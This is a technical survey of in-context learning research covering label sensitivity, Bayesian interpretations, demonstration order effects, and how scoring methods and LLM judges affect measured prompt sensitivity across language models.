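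The merged adapters did well in practice. In their conference slides, Jukić and Šnajder compare three ways to use 32 demonstrations with Llama 3. On RTE, putting all 32 in the prompt gave 75.3 per cent, hardly more than the 75.1 with sixteen. Training one adapter on all 32 gave 87.9, and merging two adapters trained on sixteen each gave 87.1. Merging did better than the single adapter on CoLA (68.4 against 64.6) but worse on QNLI (81.5 against 83.1), where its standard deviation was also much larger (5.0 points against 0.9).

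Eight merged adapters, with 128 demonstrations in total, reached 92.8 per cent on RTE and 57.0 on elementary mathematics. Batch-ICL scored 85.6 and 45.5 with the same number of demonstrations. Merging therefore allows a user to draw on more labelled examples than fit in one prompt, but it requires training more adapters.

A trained student can also take demonstrations in its prompt. It scored 86.0 on RTE with sixteen demonstrations in the adapter, and 87.3 with sixteen more in the prompt.

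### Why the student beats its teacher

The loss only trains the student to match the teacher, so it's odd that the student outperforms it. Averaging over example orders could explain this for WILDA-S, but not for WILDA-F, whose teacher uses the same order throughout. WILDA-F still reached 83.4 per cent on RTE, and its average gain over the ordinary prompt across the nine tasks was about two thirds that of WILDA-S, so most of the improvement must come from something other than averaging.

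Jukić and Šnajder explain it as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a student model trained on a teacher's imperfect labels becomes more accurate than the teacher. They describe two processes. In pseudo-label correction, the student overrides some of the teacher's wrong answers on the training queries. For example, if ten similar reviews are all negative and the teacher labels eight of them correctly, a student that treats similar reviews alike gives all ten the majority label, which corrects the other two. In coverage expansion, the corrections spread to new queries that resemble the training ones.

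Their evidence comes from WILDA-S on the combined GLUE tasks. They checked whether the student treats similar inputs alike by estimating how much its output can change when the input changes slightly. The exact bound on this change, the Lipschitz constant, is too hard to compute for a language model, so they used the overall size of the derivatives of the output with respect to the input instead. This was clearly smaller for the student than for the ordinary prompt, and also smaller than for an adapter fine-tuned directly on examples in a prompt-like pattern. The share of the teacher's errors that the student corrected rose during training, and levelled off sooner on SST and QNLI than on the other tasks.

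Corrections were rarer for new queries that were farther, in the final hidden states, from the nearest training query the teacher had labelled correctly. The correlation was −0.97, and −0.92 on related datasets. Answers to queries with no correctly labelled neighbour nearby were more likely to change from right to wrong.

This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Queries close to a correctly labelled one may be easier, in which case a student would correct more of them regardless of how their neighbours were labelled. A stronger test would change the teacher's answers in one region and check whether the student's answers to new queries nearby change to match.

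The explanation also works only when the teacher's errors are scattered. If the teacher had mislabelled all ten reviews in the example, the student would have learned the mistake. The explanation therefore doesn't cover a bias that affects most queries in the same way.

The comparison also lacks a prompt with calibrated scores. Batch calibration requires no training and could have used the same 100 unlabelled queries, so it is unclear how much of the 10.9-point gain on RTE its simple subtraction would have achieved.

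## The view that examples mainly call up a task the model already knows

Methods that store a shift, or train one into an adapter, assume that the demonstrations add something to the model. Some researchers doubt that they add much. A language model has been trained on many film reviews and already associates praise with the word "positive". These researchers think a few demonstrations mostly determine which of its existing abilities the model uses. In their view, this depends on the topic of the texts, the label words and the layout, and only a little on which label is paired with each text.

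If this view is right, the model identifies the task in large part from the form of the prompt, so a method that removed every effect of form would also remove much of what makes demonstrations useful.

### Random labels

The best-known evidence comes from demonstrations with random labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared prompts with no demonstrations, prompts with sixteen correctly labelled demonstrations, and prompts with sixteen texts whose labels were picked at random from the task's label words. They used six language models with 0.8 to 175 billion weights and up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested each model with a direct method, which scores each label given the text, and a channel method, which scores the text given each label.

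Min and colleagues found that demonstrations with correct labels clearly beat no demonstrations in most cases. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered the score by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, the demonstrations still kept 92 to 100 per cent of their benefit in three of the four combinations of model and task type they tested. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, the score fell by nearly 10 points.

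Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most 2 with the channel method, where the model doesn't have to produce a label. Prompts that listed only the texts or only the labels performed about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, these models don't learn new tasks from a prompt.

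However, random labels are a weak test of whether a model ignores how inputs and labels are paired. In a task with two classes, about eight of sixteen random labels are right, so the examples give as much evidence for the usual meaning of the labels as against it. A model that weighed the pairings correctly would therefore keep its answers, and its accuracy would stay as stable as that of a model that ignored them.

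### When correct labels matter

A reply appeared within months. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that averages over many datasets hide large differences between them. They varied the percentage *s* of correct labels in the demonstrations and fitted a straight line to the accuracy *y*:

y = β₀ + β₁ s

The slope β₁ is the loss in accuracy for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. Across 17 classification datasets it was as high as 0.309, a loss of 31 points when all the labels are wrong instead of right. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The slope was low mainly on tasks where the model hardly beat guessing even with correct labels, so it had little accuracy to lose.

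They also measured how much of the demonstrations' benefit depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

If the three accuracies are 80, 75 and 60 per cent, the ratio is 5/20, so a quarter of the benefit depends on the labels being right. The ratio rose with the number of demonstrations and fell when the template described the task in more detail. This partly supports the recognition view, since correct labels matter less when the template already explains the task.

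In the most striking result, GPT-J's accuracy on a hate speech dataset differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. This does not necessarily show that the model learned how the texts relate to their labels, because the classes in this dataset are unbalanced. Suppose nine texts in ten are harmless, and a model gives every query the most common label among the demonstrations. It would score 90 per cent with correct labels and 10 per cent with all the labels swapped, which is also an 80-point gap, without ever comparing a text with its label.

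Yoo and colleagues suspected such an effect and repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with balanced demonstrations. The slope fell but was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and 0.31 for GPT-J. Label frequency therefore explains some of the sensitivity, but the pairings matter too.

Accuracy can also miss some of the effect of random labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the log-probability of the right label in models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families. They tested every number of demonstrations from zero to as many as fit in the prompt. Random labels lowered the log-probability in almost every case where the model did better than guessing. For the Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, they did so on all nine tasks. On SST-2, that model's log-probability fell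 by 0.51, which means that the probability of the right label typically fell by 40 per cent.

Accuracy often changed much less, because a margin can shrink a lot without changing sign. The harm also grew with the number of demonstrations and tended to be greater in larger models. Min and colleagues measured only accuracy and F1, mostly with sixteen demonstrations and models of at most 13 billion weights, which explains much of the disagreement.

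### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that work together in an ordinary prompt. Task recognition means identifying a known task from the texts and the label words, without using how they are paired. Task learning means learning the mapping from the pairs. In a two-class task, a model with only one of these abilities would behave as follows.

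| Labels in the demonstrations | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | right answers | right answers |
| Random | right answers | guesses |
| Abstract, such as 0 and 1 | guesses | right answers |
| Flipped | the usual labels | the flipped labels |

Pan and colleagues tested models with 0.35 to 175 billion parameters on 16 datasets, using correct, random and abstract labels. They reassigned the abstract symbols for every test question, because models tend to associate even "0" with "negative".

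With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained little from more demonstrations, but large models improved steadily. With sixteen demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Task recognition therefore appears even in small models and changes little with scale, while learning improves with model size.

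The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both during training and found that they compete. The model was worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger.

Success with abstract labels doesn't prove that a model has learned a new task. A model that already distinguishes praise from complaint only has to learn that "1" stands for praise. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that learning such labels could be an advanced form of recognition. Tasks where the distinction itself is new provide better evidence that a model has learned a task.

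One such task is an arbitrary rule about numbers. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of sixteen random numbers, each labelled by whether a hidden weighted sum was above or below a threshold. After sixteen examples of each class, the largest version of Codex, an OpenAI model for computer code, beat guessing by 19 percentage points. No smaller version beat it by more than 9. With 100 test questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so a lead of 9 might be luck, but a lead of 19 is very unlikely to be.

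Kossen and colleagues used private messages that two of them had exchanged. The models had to identify who wrote each message, and they can't have learned either person's style in training. All but one of the models did better than guessing. So the strict claim that models learn no new mapping from a prompt is false, at least for these models. The result doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a few demonstrations of a familiar task work mostly through recognition.

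### A Bayesian account

A theory from 2022 puts recognition and learning into one formula. In *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues suppose that a hidden concept lies behind each training document and that the model learns these concepts in training. The demonstrations are then evidence about which concept applies. If θ stands for a candidate task and D for the demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives

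p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · Πᵢ p(xᵢ | θ) · p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The prior p(θ) is how plausible the task was before the prompt. Each demonstration contributes one factor for its text, p(xᵢ | θ), and one for its label given the text, p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ). To answer a query x, the model averages over the tasks:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D)

The text factors explain why the topic matters even when the labels are random, since film reviews suggest sentiment whatever the labels are. The label factors also rule out tasks that use other label words. Recognition and learning are then parts of the same calculation, and they differ in how much the labels have to contribute.

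The formula also shows how quickly evidence should overcome a prior. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to two tasks, sentiment with the usual labels and sentiment with the labels flipped, and the usual version starts out a thousand times more likely. Suppose also that the model assigns a one in ten chance to each label being a mistake. Each flipped demonstration then has probability 0.9 under the flipped task and 0.1 under the usual one, so it multiplies the odds of the flipped task by 9. Three demonstrations multiply the odds by 729, which isn't quite enough to overcome the prior. Four multiply them by 6,561, which makes the flipped task more than six times as likely as the usual one. If the usual task started out a million times more likely, seven demonstrations would be enough.

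### Whether demonstrations can override the prior

Flipped labels test this prediction directly. Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations but scored the models against the correct answers, so a model that follows the flipped demonstrations scores below 50 per cent. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with no labels flipped to 22.5 per cent with all of them flipped. Accuracy for Google's PaLM, which has up to 540 billion weights, fell as low as 31 per cent. The original GPT-3 models never scored clearly worse than guessing, and small models hardly changed their answers.

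The prompts contained 32 demonstrations, sixteen per class. If a learner expects one label in ten to be wrong, 32 flipped demonstrations multiply the odds that the task uses flipped labels by about 10³⁰. No reasonable prior is strong enough to outweigh that, so the small models must have made poor use of the pairings between inputs and labels.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made the prior harder to override. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, didn't fall below chance even when every label was flipped. But Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning the unrelated labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest model size. The tuning evidently improved task learning but increased the model's reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

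Kossen and colleagues found that models usually override the prior only partly. With flipped demonstrations, their models predicted the flipped labels better than chance. But the predictions remained less certain than with the usual labels, and this gap levelled off as they added demonstrations. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference in the end. With arbitrary labels such as A and B, the models learned faster than with flipped labels and slower than with the usual ones.

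In exact Bayesian inference, the prior's influence fades as evidence accumulates, so the levelling off counts against an exact Bayesian account. However, the models' context windows limited the number of demonstrations, and a longer prompt might have narrowed the gap further. The disagreement with Wei and colleagues is partly about what counts as overriding, because a model can change most of its answers and still be much less confident in them.

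Subtracting an offset can't fix this problem, because the errors go in opposite directions: in a flipped task, the old meaning of the labels pushes positive reviews towards "positive" and negative reviews towards "negative". Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, call the reliance on familiar meanings a shortcut and propose a calibration method that takes the demonstrations into account. They report improvements with both ordinary and unrelated label words.

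Ambiguous demonstrations offer a way to measure the prior. When two rules fit every demonstration equally well, the label factors cancel when the rules are compared, and if the texts don't favour either rule, only the ratio of the priors is left. Si and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3 such demonstrations, then tested them on texts where the two rules disagree. Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over features such as length or the final punctuation mark. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original version tended to go by shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version went by meaning.

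These priors could be hard to shift. The instruction-tuned model followed the less usual rule in 30.5 per cent of cases. An instruction naming that rule added 24 percentage points, and a short explanation after each demonstration added 34. But when the intended rule was the final punctuation mark, the model kept judging by sentiment, even when instructions or demonstrations ruled sentiment out.

### Overriding one habit with another ability

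Recent work on models that read images suggests a different way to override a prior. A model shown a peacock with three legs often answers two when asked how many legs it has. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected ordinary images and images that contradict expectations for five tasks, such as counting legs and naming the shape of a road sign. They balanced the labels in the demonstrations where possible, so a preference for frequent labels can't explain the gains from in-context learning.

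Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL by 27.2 points on the unexpected images and 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-weight version gained 15.1 points on the unexpected images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Part of the difference between the two kinds of images is a ceiling effect, since accuracy on the ordinary ones was already high.

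The counting results are harder to explain that way. The two models gained about 30 points on the unexpected images and lost 6 or 7 on the ordinary ones. This would make sense if the demonstrations made the models count the legs they saw instead of recalling the usual number. They would then make some mistakes on an ordinary peacock, because counting is less reliable there than recall.

Wang and colleagues also found that demonstrations help little when the model's visual ability is weak or missing. This supports a modified version of the recognition view, in which demonstrations can override a strong expectation by calling up another ability the model already has. Smaller models benefited less, and shuffling the labels in their demonstrations made little difference, much as Min and colleagues found with language models.

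### The martingale test

Because the Bayesian formula is a product over the demonstrations, an ideal learner ignores their order. Falck and colleagues test a related property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

Suppose a learner with no initial view about how common positive reviews are has seen three positive labels and one negative. Laplace's rule of succession, the Bayesian answer in this case, says that after k positive labels out of n the next one is positive with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Here that is 4/6, or 2/3. If the next label is positive, the estimate rises to 5/7, and if it is negative, the estimate falls to 4/7. The learner expects the first outcome two thirds of the time, so its average estimate after the next label is

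(2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3

If a learner treats examples as independent draws from one unknown source, its predictions must form a martingale, meaning that the expected value of the next prediction always equals the current one.

A learner with a recency bias fails the test. Suppose it repeats the last label with probability 0.9. After a positive label, it gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the next label, but its average prediction for the label after that is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. To test a language model, one can let it extend a sequence many times with its own samples and compare the later predictions with the first. Falck and colleagues report violations and conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian in this sense.

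A failure shows that the model doesn't treat the examples as independent draws from one source, but its predictions may still be coherent, because the learner that repeats labels would be right if labels came in runs. Order matters in most of the text that language models train on, so some sensitivity to it may be sensible in general but misplaced here. The test also doesn't measure how much this sensitivity reduces accuracy.

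### Examples that disagree with each other

When the task changes partway through a prompt, the order of the examples is informative. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of demonstrations with usual and flipped labels in three arrangements: usual first, flipped first, or alternating. By the end of the prompt, the models' predictions leaned towards whichever labelling came last. That is a mistake if all the examples are equally relevant, but reasonable if the task may have changed.

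Earlier examples can also have too much influence. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the outputs of linear and quadratic functions from examples. They then gave the models linear examples followed by quadratic ones and asked them to predict an output of the quadratic function. More linear examples made the prediction worse. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but by less and less.

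The functions never switched within a training sequence, so these models were never trained to discard the early examples. Models whose training ended with the target type of function recovered fastest, while models that saw both types in random order throughout training were the least robust.

### Learning that order doesn't matter

Two studies from 2026 suggest that suitable training can reduce sensitivity to order, as one would expect if that sensitivity comes from training. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on ten million synthetic sequences, each containing several sets of examples. The examples within a set were independent given the hidden rule behind them. Like ordinary language models, this transformer had nothing in its design that made it ignore order.

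Zhu and colleagues shuffled the sets, or the points within them, ten times for each test case in a task with yes-or-no answers. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between predictions from two orders was at most 0.0002. When two yes-or-no predictions are close to 50 per cent and differ by δ, the divergence is about 2δ², so 0.0002 corresponds to a difference of one percentage point. Order mattered less than the model's other errors, since the predictions differed from a near-exact Bayesian calculation by 0.005, or about five points by the same conversion.

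Invariance learned in this way may not hold outside the training data. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained models on temperatures from the first half of a year and tested them on the second half. A version that ignored the order of the related datasets when combining them did better than the ordinary transformer that read the same data. They suggest that ignoring order kept this version from relying on patterns that no longer applied.

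Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned pretrained language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then shuffled the earlier trials in the prompt 50 times for each prediction. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent of the others. It changed them considerably in another experiment, where people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Order should matter there, because each offer depended on the previous answer.

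This suggests that a model can learn when order matters, but the evidence is only one experiment of each kind. A model could also pass the odd-one-out test by ignoring the earlier trials, since a person's previous choices may reveal little about the next one. Both studies used narrow training data, so they don't show that the same training would make a general-purpose model insensitive to the order of any demonstrations a user writes.

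### When the most common label is evidence

When examples are independent, their order carries no information, but the number of times each label appears may. If a user draws sixteen reviews at random and twelve are positive, positive reviews are probably common, and a good learner should allow for this when a new review is hard to judge. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next review is positive at 13/18, or 72 per cent. The log-odds are log(13/5), or about 0.96, so the learner should add nearly one unit to every margin in favour of "positive". This shift is part of the task signal, even though it looks exactly like an offset.

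Two results show that label frequencies can be useful. Yoo and colleagues found that accuracy on unbalanced datasets fell when they replaced representative demonstrations with balanced ones. Min and colleagues found that random labels did even less harm when they appeared in the same proportions as the true labels, so some of the small loss from random labels evidently came from the wrong proportions.

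The same lean is an error when the label counts in the prompt don't indicate how common each label is among the queries. A user may choose the demonstrations to illustrate each class, or include extra examples of a rare class because it is hard to recognise. The tests that measured majority label bias in GPT-3 were balanced, so any lean towards the more frequent label lowered accuracy on average. Nothing in the prompt showed that the tests were balanced, so the error came partly from the mismatch between the demonstrations and the test.

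A model can also favor a label more than the evidence justifies. In a task with 14 equally likely classes, the 14-class version of Laplace's rule gives the label of a single demonstration a probability of 2/15 and every other label 1/15. That two-to-one advantage should decide only close cases. It doesn't justify repeating the label for queries that clearly belong to another class, as GPT-3 often did. Label frequency also can't explain recency bias, because reordering the demonstrations doesn't change the counts.

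Calibration methods that assume balanced classes remove the justified part of the model's lean toward one class along with the rest. A user who knows that the demonstrations are a random sample of the cases to come can restore that part. With two classes and k positive demonstrations out of n, the user adds log((k + 1)/(n − k + 1)) to each margin after calibration. Users should not add this term if they chose the demonstrations by hand.

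## The view that most of the sensitivity comes from scoring and from weak models

Correcting a model for the effects of its prompt is worthwhile only if those effects are real and likely to last. Sceptics doubt both, arguing that crude scoring rules mark correct answers wrong when a prompt changes how a model phrases them, and that much of the remaining sensitivity occurs in small or old models.

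### How rigid scoring creates apparent sensitivity

The best evidence about scoring comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used twelve templates for each of six benchmarks, varying the wording of the instructions, the numbering of the options and the way the prompt asked for an answer.

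Researchers often grade multiple-choice tests by log-likelihood scoring. A script compares the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels where the answer should begin and takes the most probable label as the model's answer, so the model never writes anything. For open questions, a script typically searches the written answer for a fixed pattern and compares the matching text with a reference answer.

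Both rules fail when a model answers in a form that the script wasn't written to handle. In an invented example, the right option is B. Under one template, the model gives "B" a probability of 0.8 as its first token and "A" a probability of 0.1, so the script marks it right. Under another template, the model is about to write "The answer is B", so "The" has a probability of 0.98, "A" has 0.004 and "B" has 0.003. The script records A and marks the model wrong, although the model would have written the correct answer.

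The margin of B over A drops from log 8 (2.1) to log 0.75 (−0.3). The model isn't choosing between the letters at that position, so the drop only appears to show that the template biased it towards A. A calibration method that uses these probabilities would correct a number that has little to do with the model's answer.

### Replacing the script with a judge

Hua and colleagues replaced the script with a judge, another language model that is given the question and checks whether the written response matches the reference answer in meaning. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points under log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

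Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma's accuracy ranged from 25 per cent, the result of guessing among four options, to 90 per cent, its average under the judge. The standard deviation was 28 points. It can't be much larger than half the range, about 33 points, so most templates must have scored near one end or the other. One would expect this from a script that works with some templates and breaks with others.

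The choice of template also affected which model scored best. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates. An average of 1 means that every template gives the same ranking.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
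| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.92 on ARC-Challenge means that most pairs of templates gave the same ranking or nearly the same one. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the ranking of the four open models still changed considerably between templates. Adding the commercial models raises the correlations, probably because they beat the open ones under almost any template.

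A judge isn't always necessary. On the MATH benchmark, the script simplified each expression and checked whether it was algebraically equal to the reference. Agreement between the rankings was 0.96 whether the script or the judge scored the answers.

The multiple-choice comparison changes both the scoring method and what is scored, since the judge evaluates a finished answer while the log-likelihood script uses probabilities from before the model has written anything. Some of the stability may therefore come from letting the model write freely. The result is reassuring for people who read the model's text, but less useful for programs that rely on label probabilities, as most calibration methods do.

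The twelve templates also varied only the instructions, so the experiment doesn't test the order or choice of demonstrations. Demonstrations show the model what form the answer should take. A model that has just read four reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", will probably continue with one of those words. Bad scoring is therefore a less convincing explanation for the large swings that reordering caused in early GPT-3 models. Label probabilities also aren't always the less stable measure. Seleznyov and colleagues found that small models varied more across formats when they wrote out their answers.

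Newer models' average scores also stay steady when the wording changes. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5, a paraphrased 18-item questionnaire ten times each. The 32 average scores correlated at 0.99 with those from the original wording. But these are opinion items without right answers, and an average over ten runs can stay the same while individual answers change.

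### Answers that change behind a stable average

Hua and colleagues' own human ratings show that an average can hide a lot of variation between templates on individual questions. For each benchmark, people checked the answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The answers came from Gemma 2 on the multiple-choice tests and from GPT-4.1-mini on the others. The table gives the share of questions on which the twelve answers were either all correct or all incorrect.

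| Benchmark | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter. By the same figures, the choice of template determined whether the models answered correctly on more than a quarter of the questions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

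A deviation of half a point on ARC-Challenge is compatible with this. The benchmark has 1,172 test questions. If 14 per cent of them were coin tosses from one template to the next and the rest were settled, the standard deviation of the accuracy would be

√(0.14 × 0.25 / 1172) = 0.0055

or about half a point. So the judge's result is good evidence that no template pushed many answers from right to wrong together. It doesn't rule out scattered changes, which matter to anyone who depends on a single answer.

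*Measured or Real?* (2026) found a similar gap when it ran 15 models on the 2,365 questions of ARC-Easy with 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of demonstrations. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights varied by at most 4 points across the combinations, but its results under one combination were a poor guide to which questions it would get right under another. On a scale where 1 means that the results reliably identify the hard questions, a single combination scored 0.58 for this model and no higher than 0.65 for any model. Averaging over all 32 combinations raised this model's score to 0.98.

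### Whether the judges are stable

A judge is itself a language model with a prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. One pair asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated prompts unchanged, because a judge can disagree with itself for reasons unrelated to wording. They then calculated

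cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

For example, Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating every time when the prompt was repeated unchanged, but only 66.8 per cent of the time when the instruction was reworded, so rewording lowered agreement by 33.2 percentage points. The averages over judges were as follows.

| Task | Cost of rewording (points) |
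|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Which of two responses is better | 4.5 |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 |

These averages leave out judges that gave the same answer to identical prompts less than 90 per cent of the time on a task. A judge whose answers often change on identical prompts has little agreement left to lose, so a small drop in agreement would not show that it is stable. The width of the rating scale explains much of the coherence result. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into high and low, the drop in agreement shrank to 7.4 points.

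A faulty experiment can also exaggerate sensitivity. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look more sensitive to wording than it was.

None of the four tasks gives the judge a reference answer, which should make the work easier. Hua and colleagues also kept the judging instruction fixed while they varied the templates, so a judge's sensitivity to its own instruction wouldn't by itself make the templates look different. The greater danger is that a judge scores some phrasings of a correct answer higher than others. The human ratings closely matched the judge's decisions, which is evidence against a large error of this kind.

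Still, the choice of judge affected the result for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The two judges gave similar figures for the other six models.

### Whether more demonstrations remove the effect of order

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reproduces the finding that the order of demonstrations matters less in classification as more are added. It attributes the finding to Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, and Baek, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*.

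For mathematics problems with worked solutions, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* compares five random orders of the same demonstrations and reports that the deviation in accuracy grows with the number of demonstrations. A repeat of the experiment with new demonstrations gave more mixed results, shown here in percentage points.

| Model and task | 16 shots | 32 | 64 | Most shots tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 (128 shots) |
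| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 (128 shots) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 (90 shots) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 (90 shots) |

A standard deviation estimated from only five orders is uncertain by about a third. The evidence that more worked solutions increase the effect of order is therefore weaker than the evidence that they fail to remove it.

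Some of the smaller deviations might not come from order. The number theory test has 540 questions, so if one in eight were a coin toss, accuracy would vary by 0.76 points, as it did for Qwen3-14B with 128 demonstrations. Scoring could also contribute, since a script extracted each answer and required an exact match.

Llama's deviations on geometry are too large for independent coin tosses to explain. They fell to 0.7 to 1.6 points when the demonstrations used solutions Llama had written itself, even though all of these ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy also rose, from between 22 and 33 per cent with the dataset's own solutions to about 36 per cent with Llama's. So most of the order effect here depended on the style of the demonstrations, and perhaps on whether the model could follow them.

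The paper proposes that a good order of demonstrations moves gradually from one idea to the next. It represents each demonstration as a vector and measures the angle of each turn in the path from one vector to the next. Across random orders, sharper turns were associated with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55.

### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Few published tests of demonstration order and format appear to cover the leading models of late 2026. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-5-nano was about as sensitive to order as the average open model, but it is a small model. The closest test of a large model is in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, already several versions old.

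That test compared a smooth order with a deliberately jagged order of the same demonstrations. With 16 geometry demonstrations, GPT-5.2 got 80.4 per cent with the smooth order and 72.7 with the jagged one. The difference is 37 of 479 questions, which is probably too many to be chance. With 128 demonstrations, the difference was only 0.6 points. In number theory, it went from 2.4 points with 16 demonstrations to 3.2 with 128. The two orders were built to be very different, so two random orders would usually produce a smaller gap in accuracy, but the result shows that a strong model can still be sensitive to order.

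More recently, *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,700 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question with the options in eight different orders, and no model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 points between orders.

Many individual answers still changed. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol chose a different answer on 170 questions. It went from right to wrong on 56, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong option to another on 52, so its score rose by six questions.

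But most of these changes were run-to-run randomness and would have happened without reordering. Song and colleagues also asked each question eight times with the options in their original order, and GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer every time on only 82 per cent of the questions. Across the six models, the share of questions with a changed answer was only 2.1 to 7.2 points higher with reordering than with plain repetition. This is a strong point for the sceptics, since an experiment that runs each prompt once can't distinguish randomness from an effect of order. The difference may understate the effect of order for the least consistent models, because many of their answers already changed under plain repetition.

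Stronger models were very stable on easier questions. On the 487 questions that every model in the main comparison answered correctly at first, GPT-6.1-sol was right in all eight orders 98.4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.7 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 96.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The figure for GLM-5.3-Flash, also a recent model, was only 69.6 per cent.

A stronger model can give steadier answers without being less biased. If its margins are twice as large, the same offset or interaction will change the sign of fewer of them. On questions that are hard for the model, the margins are small again and the sensitivity can return. This may be why Gemma 2 was consistent across the same twelve templates on 86 per cent of ARC-Challenge questions but only 52 per cent of GPQA questions.

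But accuracy doesn't fully determine stability. *Measured or Real?* compares two Qwen models that each have half a billion weights and an average accuracy of 61 per cent. Across the 32 prompts, the older model's accuracy varied by 8 points, while the newer Qwen2.5 model's varied by 26. Most of the newer model's variation came from changing the number of demonstrations.

### More options and more decisions

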